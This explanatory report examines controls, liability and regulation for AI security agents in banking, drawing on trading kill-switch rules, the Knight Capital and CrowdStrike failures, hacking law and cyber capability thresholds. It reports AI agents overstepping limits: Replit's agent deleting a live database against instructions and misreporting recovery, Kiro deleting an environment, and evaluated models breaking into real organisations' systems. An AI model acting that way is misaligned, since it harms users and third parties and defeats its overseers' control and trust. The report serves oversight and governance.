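Besides covering records, the rules for algorithmic trading limit what the software can do and make sure that staff can stop it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers and dealers with direct access to trading venues. These firms must have controls that block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set financial limit, and orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the firm must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

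The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows manual pre-trade checks only for trades that people handle entirely by hand. Otherwise, the checks must be automated. Firms may use another company's control software, but they can't rely only on the supplier's assurance that it works. A bank could apply both principles to an AI agent by putting limits on the agent's actions in separate software that neither the agent nor its vendor can change.

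The MiFID II standard on algorithmic trading, the European Commission's Regulation 2017/589, is more detailed. Most of its controls have a rough equivalent for a security agent:

| Trading control | Possible equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|
| Test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading | Test the agent on a copy of the network |
| Set limits on orders, positions and markets before deployment | Start with office laptops and add servers later |
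| Block orders above a maximum value or volume | Allow no more than three server isolations an hour |
| Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Suspend the agent's power to isolate more machines until a named person restores it |
| Raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event | Page the engineer on call as soon as the agent isolates a server |
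| Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Be able to stop the agent and cancel its queued actions |

The standard's term for the last of these is "kill functionality". ESMA (2017) considers it essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. Compliance staff must always have access to the control or be able to reach someone who does. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Staff may submit an order that the limits have blocked only if the risk management function verifies the exception and a designated person authorises it for that trade alone.

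### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, showed in August 2012 what happens without such limits. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The router's servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

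In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a setting in each order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days a technician copied the code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

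Knight's staff then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013).

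Knight had a tool for watching its positions, and senior staff saw them growing soon after the market opened. But the tool relied on people to notice problems, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have exposed the fault early. A similar check at the bank would compare the number of machines the agent isolates with the number of incidents it has reported.

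A security agent that responds to a fault by rolling back a recent change could repeat the failed repair by Knight's technicians, and do it faster. A rollback is also a change to a live system, so it should face the same limits as any other change.

### The CrowdStrike update

Security software caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a program installed on customers' computers, runs partly in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says that the company released a configuration update at 04:09 UTC to detect a newly observed attack technique, and corrected it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all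 Windows devices, but they included machines that run many critical services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition file for this type of detection, which listed 21 inputs, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it, but one of the new detection rules required a specific value. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software missed the problem because it was also built for 21 inputs.

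Like CrowdStrike, the vendor of an AI agent can change how its product behaves for all its customers at once. No AI model made CrowdStrike's mistake, and the company distinguishes these detection rules from the sensor's AI features. CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first and spreads only if they keep working. It also lets customers choose when and where to install such updates. Customers who receive an update in a later stage wait longer for protection against new attacks. Staging also works only if someone checks the results between stages, and Knight's staged rollout did not prevent its failure.

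The outage also shows why reversibility is hard to judge in advance. CrowdStrike corrected the file quickly, but many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage, and lawsuits followed. The bank's agent kept its action reversible by leaving the management connection open when it isolated the payment server. A bank should test that connection before relying on it.

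### Stopping a defence can help the attacker

Switching off a security agent during an attack may leave the intruder unopposed, whereas a trading firm that stops its algorithm has usually stopped making things worse, even if it is left with shares it doesn't want. A trading kill switch also cancels unexecuted orders. If the security agent's switch similarly cancels the agent's actions in progress, it could reconnect the intruder to the payment server.

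Attackers can also exploit these limits. If the agent shuts down after three isolations in an hour, an intruder can set off false alarms on three unimportant servers and then attack a fourth server. Reaching the limit should therefore only stop the agent from isolating more machines, so that it can keep monitoring, alerting people and maintaining existing isolations. Staff also need a separate control for reversing those isolations one at a time.

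A "safe state" is hard to define for a security agent. An office file server is probably safer offline when nobody knows what is happening, but a hospital server that displays patients' drug allergies may be safer online, even with an intruder on it. The deploying firm has to choose a default for each important system before an attack, because whoever uses the stop control during one won't have time to work it out.

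Trading limits also have the advantage of a common unit, because a firm can add up its exposure in dollars. A limit on the number of isolated machines would treat three laptops the same as three payment servers. The bank could instead estimate the cost per hour of having each machine offline and cap the total across isolated machines. These estimates would be rough, but less misleading than a count of machines.

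### Emergency patches under DORA

The techniques DORA mentions for protecting networks include automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. DORA also requires banks to design network connections that they can cut instantly. These provisions support giving the agent some power to isolate machines, but don't specify which ones.

The technical standard under DORA is more cautious about patches and other changes. A bank must test patches, set deadlines for installing them, and have a procedure for missed deadlines. It must also plan how to abort a change or recover from one that fails. Emergency changes can be approved afterwards, but the procedure for them must still include safeguards.

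It is doubtful that the agent's patch at 2:44 was an emergency. The server had been offline for half an hour, so an outside intruder could no longer reach it and a person had time to review the patch. Installing the patch also meant restarting the server, which erases its memory and possibly the best evidence of whether there was an intruder at all. The agent should have prepared the patch, saved a copy of the memory and waited.

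Some patches are too urgent to wait for case-by-case approval. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that exists on 400 of the bank's servers, isolating them all would force the bank to close. The bank could instead pre-authorise the agent to install the software maker's patch once it has been tested on a copy, starting with a few servers and continuing only if they keep working. Approvers must be independent, so the security team that runs the agent shouldn't grant this authority alone. Code the agent writes needs closer review than the maker's patch, which other customers may already have installed.

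### Identities and permissions for agents

Limits on an agent's authority work only if other systems can verify its identity and permissions. ASD and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and refusing access to any agent missing from a central register. Agents should get temporary credentials for high-impact actions that expire when the job is done, and they must not be able to change their own privileges. Systems should check permission at every request, because an approval given when the agent started may no longer be valid.

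These measures also help against the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program with greater rights into acting for them. The insider who wanted the firewall logs deleted used the patching agent this way. The agencies would hold every request to delete logs until a person approves it.

One proposal is to require several agents to agree before taking an action with moderate stakes, and to require a person's agreement as well when the stakes are high. Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so their agreement may be less reliable than it appears. A fixed rule, or an agent built on a different developer's model, would be a better second check.

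There is no settled technical standard yet for which remedial actions an AI agent may take on its own. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper published in February. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments. Banks buying agents now will have to write their own requirements into contracts.

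In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore it. His instruction was only text in a conversation and did not remove the agent's access to the database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

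The other incident involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an Amazon cloud system two months earlier, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours and, according to Amazon, affected a single cost-tracking service in one region. Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon called the incident user error because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. That explanation is plausible for the permissions, but it doesn't explain why Kiro treated deletion as a reasonable repair. Neither agent was doing security work, but a security agent that can rebuild a server could make the same choice.

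## Who answers when automated remediation does harm

Harm from an automated action often has several causes, as in the Kiro deletion, and those who caused it aren't always the ones who must explain it or pay for the damage.

### Cause, accountability and liability

A person, company or system is causally responsible for a harm if its act or omission contributed to it. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to those entitled to ask, and to face consequences such as losing a job or a licence. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm or be punished for it.

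The haulage drivers' late wages had many causes, including the agent's decision, the setting that let it isolate servers, and perhaps an administrator who logged in from a hotel without telling anyone. The administrator isn't accountable for the outage unless she broke a rule. The bank's board is accountable to supervisors, even though no director worked directly with the agent. The bank's liability to the haulage company depends partly on the terms of the company's account. Although the agent can be a cause of harm, only people and companies can answer for it, because the agent has no money, licence or legal personality.

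A bank can also be liable without being at fault, for instance when payment law requires it to refund a theft it could not have prevented. A manager can be accountable for a reckless decision that happened to hurt nobody.

### Four ways the night could have gone wrong

Suppose the logins were innocent and the agent isolated a healthy server. In a second version, the agent dismissed a real attack, and the intruder stole money and customer data. In a third, the agent patched a small program that links customers' accounting software to the bank, and the patch corrupted the haulage company's accounts. In a fourth, an attacker hijacked the agent and used its permissions to move money.

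| What happened | Operator and approving manager | Bank | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated a healthy server | Manager, for allowing it on a payment server; operator, for ignoring a page | To customers, under contract and payment law; to supervisors | To the bank, under contract | To the vendor, under contract |
| Dismissed a real attack | Manager, for weak testing or too little review | To customers, for stolen money and leaked data; to supervisors | To the bank, if the product fell short of what the contract promised | To the vendor, under contract |
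| Broke a customer's system | Whoever approved an untested patch | To the customer, in contract or negligence | To the bank, under contract; to individuals, for a defective product | To individuals, if the model was a defective component |
| Obeyed an attacker | Manager, for excessive permissions | To customers and supervisors, as for a missed attack | To the bank, for leaving out expected protections | To the vendor, if it broke a promise about safeguards |

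Operators and managers normally answer to their employer, and sometimes to a regulator. Outsiders rarely sue them personally.

The haulage company's claim for the late payment may depend on its contract with the bank. EU payment law generally makes a bank responsible for executing payments correctly and on time, and the exception for abnormal events outside the bank's control would hardly cover its own software. But banks may agree different terms with business customers. English and American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses in negligence from a company they had no dealings with, so the drivers would have to claim their wages from their employer.

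After a missed attack, the bank must normally refund payments that customers didn't authorise. If a data breach infringes the GDPR, people harmed by it also have a right to compensation, unless the bank proves it was not responsible in any way. Recovering those sums from the security vendor is harder, because vendors rarely promise to catch every intruder. The bank would need the decision record and its own test results to show that the product performed worse than promised.

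A hijacker is liable for the theft, but victims seldom find one with money they can recover. A careless company can sometimes defend a negligence claim by arguing that the criminal's deliberate act broke the causal link between its carelessness and the loss. That defence is weak if the company's job was to keep criminals out.

Hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after months of using sham job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) puts the loss at $6.34 billion. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) reports Binance's account that a compromised employee computer gave the attackers part of their route. A compromised security agent would be even more dangerous, because it already has the right to disable accounts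 and cut off machines.

Binance itself answered for the theft. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said within a week that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance also rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers. The FBI blamed North Korea, which is unlikely to pay damages. Few mid-sized banks could cover a loss proportionate to their size so quickly.

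### Naming a person before anything goes wrong

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators often couldn't connect a bank's failure to any particular executive. It works at three levels:

- Regulators must approve senior managers before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and one of the roles covers operations and technology.
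- The bank must certify, at least once a year, that certain other employees are fit for jobs in which they could do significant harm.
- Conduct rules, including a duty to act with skill, care and diligence, bind nearly all staff.

If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred. To do so, they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

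The certified jobs include approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, approving material changes to it, and monitoring whether it still complies with the rules. The regime has no such role specifically for security agents. One would have helped the bank, because a named and competent person would have had to approve the setting that let the agent isolate servers, and approve it again when the vendor changed the model. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from statute so that regulators could replace them with lighter ones, but a bank can name an approver even if no statute requires it.

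Holding a named person accountable may only produce a scapegoat, though. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The bank's technology chief can't inspect the model and may not hear when the developer changes it. Fining her would leave the fault in place and the companies able to fix it without penalty.

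The regime partly meets this objection by penalising people for failing to take reasonable steps rather than for bad outcomes. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He didn't run the sister company, but the regulator faulted him for not making sure TSB properly tested that company's assurances that it was ready.

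The bank's technology chief likewise controls which machines the agent may isolate, what the contract requires and whether anyone tests the off switch. If the vendor won't tell her enough about the agent, she can narrow its permissions or refuse to approve it. Holding her accountable is fair only if the bank gives her the authority to refuse, even when the security team has already paid for the product.

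This reply doesn't justify blaming the analyst who gets 79 seconds to approve each alert. The regime also doesn't cover the vendor's or the developer's engineers, who hold no regulated role at the bank.

### Negligence and contract caps

To win a negligence suit, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than the law requires, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* predicts that most civil suits over autonomous intrusions will be for negligence. AI companies will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, but each similar incident weakens that argument. A California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. The company can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury, or that others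 share the fault.

Official guidance already warns about agents with too much access, so a bank would struggle to call a wrongful isolation unforeseeable. But leaving the agent switched off could also be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time. If AI agents become clearly better than night staff at containing intruders, a bank that refuses to use one may face the same argument.

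Contracts often determine how much of a loss the bank can recover from its vendor. The cybersecurity expert Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers. Suppose the bank pays $300,000 a year for the agent and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. If a wrongful isolation costs $2 million, the bank can recover at most 15% of it. The cap binds only the bank and the vendor, but outsiders who try to sue the vendor directly face the same obstacle as the drivers, because their losses are usually only financial.

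Delta Air Lines is testing such a cap in a $500 million lawsuit against CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 led the airline to cancel 7,000 flights. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Georgia courts generally won't let a contract shield a company from liability for gross negligence, so Delta may be able to avoid the cap. To do so, it would have to prove a far more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence.

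Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the same ruling as a defeat for Delta, because the judge dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit damages on the remaining claims to less than $10 million. Reuters' reading, which is more favourable to Delta, seems fairer, since the gross negligence claim is the one that could overcome that limit.

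CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, blaming the airline's negligence for the unusually high number of cancellations. A bank should expect a similar argument if its staff take five hours to reconnect a server they could have restored in one.

A year after the outage, no court had decided whether CrowdStrike must pay, and a passengers' class action against Delta was also pending (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The US government has closed its investigation of Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

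The haulage company would likewise claim against the bank, and the claim would then pass to the vendor and perhaps the developer. If each supplier caps its liability at a low amount, the bank bears most of the loss. Congress could change this for some harms by passing the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### What insurance may leave out

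Some cyber policies cover attacks but not failures without an attacker, so they would pay nothing if the agent isolated a healthy server. Many also cover only income lost after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and the bank's payment server was offline for less than five.

Other exclusions depend on the attacker or the technology. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude certain losses caused by state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A bank that suffered a theft like Binance's might therefore have to argue with its insurer over whether North Korea was behind it. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The law firm Vorys advises companies to look for gaps in their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies.

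Policyholders sometimes win coverage disputes. Crowell & Moring describes a January 2026 ruling for Southwest Airlines over a disruption that affected about 475,000 customers. Southwest's insurer, Liberty, had refused to pay under a $10 million policy that applied only to losses above $50 million. The disputed costs included refunds and vouchers that the airline had chosen to offer. The court broadly interpreted the requirement that the losses would not have occurred "but for" the failure. That should help a bank that compensates customers before a court orders it to, but only if its policy has similar wording.

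### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company doesn't comply or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

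Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects later introduced by updates under their control. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. If a defective model makes the whole product defective, the model's developer can be liable alongside the vendor.

The directive would still do little after most failures at the bank. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally. The haulage company has no claim for its corrupted accounts, and the drivers have none for late wages. A customer who installed the same program at home and lost her family photographs might have a claim, as might a patient whose treatment went wrong because a security agent cut off a hospital system.

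An agent that the bank bought in 2025 will probably stay under the older rules. A later update could bring it under the new ones if it substantially changes the agent, and replacing the underlying model seems likely to count as such a change. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, so businesses with financial losses still depend on national law and their contracts.

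### Acting on other people's computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, is the main American anti-hacking statute. It criminalises intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Other offences cover damage, defined as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data or a system. The statute protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States.

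These offences have no exception for good motives. In the earlier example of the clinic's hijacked computer, the clinic's consent would make the agent's access lawful, but the bank's wish to protect itself would not. The statute does exempt lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by government agencies. According to Lawfare, defence is usually considered "hacking back" once it reaches beyond a company's own network.

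Attackers routinely work through other victims' machines, so an automated counterattack is likely to hit one of those victims, such as a clinic, before it reaches the attacker. Supporters of hacking back point out that private companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and must otherwise wait for the police. A March 2026 White House strategy called for companies to help disrupt attackers, but Buchalter (2026) pointed out that a strategy document cannot amend a criminal statute.

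On 12 August 2026, President Trump created an exception that lets vetted American companies enter or disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Officials must approve each operation in writing. A company must stop and report if it goes beyond the approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States. The government may also require a bond of at least $1 million.

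None of this helps when an agent needs to act at 2:14 in the morning. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), even approved companies face legal risks. Victims might still sue them under the CFAA, because it is unclear how far the exemption for government work extends to contractors. They could also be prosecuted abroad, where American approval gives no immunity.

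An agent that intrudes on its own initiative creates a different problem, because the CFAA requires intent and the law does not treat an agent as a person capable of it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that a company could be reckless if it ran a highly capable model with its safeguards off and with internet access. They cite the 1991 *Morris* case, in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread and caused damage without further instructions. But under the provision they rely on, recklessness is enough only for the damage. Prosecutors must still show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and no court has decided how that requirement applies to an autonomous agent.

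In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, an appeals court held that an AI shopping assistant's user, not its developer, was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray (2026) stress how much this depended on the design, in which the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. If a security agent connected to an outside machine from the vendor's servers, a court would have less reason to excuse the vendor. The judges also declined to set general rules for AI agents.

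Even a vendor and its customer can disagree about what was authorised. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of entering its systems without permission, while CrowdStrike relies on their subscription agreement. The Georgia court let that claim continue too, according to ch-aviation, partly because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates. The bank's contracts should therefore specify what the agent may change on customers' computers, and how. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a car owner adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after Porsche's remote update caused damage. The CFAA bars civil suits over negligently designed software, so a customer whose system breaks must show more than that the patch was defective.

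### The disclosures of July 2026

Two AI developers had to answer for intrusions by their own models in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's models before it knew whose models they were, and it contacted law enforcement, according to Above the Law. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its. A week later, it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

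On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

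Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic took full responsibility. Anthropic's own wording was narrower. The company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Meta, which reported a similar intrusion by one of its models, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Neither company accepted legal liability in these public explanations.

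Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular told The Record whether the affected organisations were considering legal action (*Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*). Mishcon de Reya said Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who carelessly or recklessly releases a system that then breaks into computers.

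### Who must report an incident

Reporting rules can force a company to give an account long before a court decides who pays. Several could apply to the same failure:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers it | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks and most other EU financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
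| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, including managed security providers | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, since September 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
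| US banking rule | Banks | An incident that materially disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, important services | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred |

Under DORA, the isolation of the payment server was probably a major incident. An incident that affects critical services counts as major if it crosses two of several thresholds, including more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function and a cost above €100,000. The bank's outage crossed the first of these, and a small fraction of the $2 million estimate would cross the second.

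It is less clear when the bank became aware of the incident, because no employee knew until the morning. DORA has no rule on whether an agent's knowledge counts as the bank's. The bank would be wise to count from 2:14, since otherwise it could delay its reports by leaving the agent unsupervised.

A missed attack may go unreported for months because nobody knows about it. The two organisations didn't know about their intrusions until Anthropic told them. The Record notes that British and European data protection rules would typically require a report about a breach like the one that exposed live data, but the victim can't make that report until someone tells it about the breach.

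If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the company running the agent may be the only one that knows. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Its definition of a serious incident centres on death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. An intrusion that causes no lasting harm might not meet that definition, even if the victim never finds out about it.

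## What makes a model high-capability

A company whose model can break into other people's networks should probably face duties, such as reporting intrusions, that would be pointless for the maker of a translation tool. Limits on who may use a model also make sense only for some models. Both kinds of rule therefore need a threshold that determines which models they cover. Regulators and developers have based it on training compute, benchmark scores, how much a model helps a human attacker, or whether it can complete a whole simulated attack.

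### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies above 10²⁶, so this model falls below both thresholds.

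Compute suits a legal trigger because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. It also tracks cyber skill to some extent, because much of that skill comes from general ability. Anthropic thinks that any cyber skill in its Sonnet 5 model probably emerged that way, without targeted training. But the compute total doesn't reflect what the training data contained or what the developer did afterwards. Training the model in the example above on 20% more text would push it over the EU's threshold, even if the extra text were unrelated to cybersecurity.

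A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves. Many cyber benchmarks use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Developers use them as a low-effort first check, but scores change quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% on one such exercise between August and November 2025.

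Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level challenges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. A legal threshold of 70% would have covered Mythos Preview under the first result but not the second.

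METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, bases the threshold on human effort instead. A model crosses it if it can solve challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. This threshold will probably stay useful longer than one based on a percentage. However, somebody has to time experts on the tasks, and solving separate challenges still doesn't show that a model can get from one break-in to the next.

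Uplift is the extra harm a human attacker can do with the model's help. An experimenter could give 20 volunteers the model and another 20 only ordinary tools, then ask both groups to break into the same test network. If nine succeed with the model and two without it, the uplift is 35 percentage points. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold by uplift. The measure is close to what people fear, but such trials are slow, and volunteers may not behave like criminals.

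The uplift a model gives attackers can also change overnight. On 3 December 2025, the makers of React, a toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw. A model that wrote a working exploit for it the day before would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same work would have helped much less once anyone could download an exploit. Google measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI, so the release of a rival model doesn't reduce the measured uplift, but an exploit posted online does.

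A simulated attack tests whether a model can get from a foothold to its goal across a whole network. It tests skills that separate puzzles don't, such as recovering from a mistake or using a stolen password to reach the next machine. AISI uses this method, and OpenAI's thresholds describe similar abilities. The result depends on how closely the simulated network resembles a real one.

### AISI's 32-step attack

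The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, has about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections of the network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

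AISI gave each model ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces a chart of the steps models completed against the tokens they used, up to 100 million. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that its testers disable some safety filters.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 |
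| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 |

Runs that failed often still completed many of the steps. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 95% confidence, 6 successes out of 10 fit a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and 3 out of 10 fit about 7% to 65%. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the split would be six to three or more uneven more than a third of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step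 attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it before the later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a new version of an existing model can change its estimates as much as a new release. A threshold should therefore apply to each version of a model rather than to the product name.

An attacker may not need a reliable model, because ten independent attempts at a 30% success rate give a 97% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less against a bank whose staff notice the first failure, but AISI acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

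The newer OpenAI models' results on Zero Energy have surpassed these figures, but the older range can still help gauge weaker models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the latest frontier models.

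### The companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member of the industry group has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks' thresholds differ considerably. OpenAI has a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and a second document for Californian and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic likewise separates its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from its legal compliance framework. Google's framework also covers its DeepMind laboratory.

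| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, roughly Tier 2 in the legal document | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical, roughly Tier 3 | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Safeguards during development as well |
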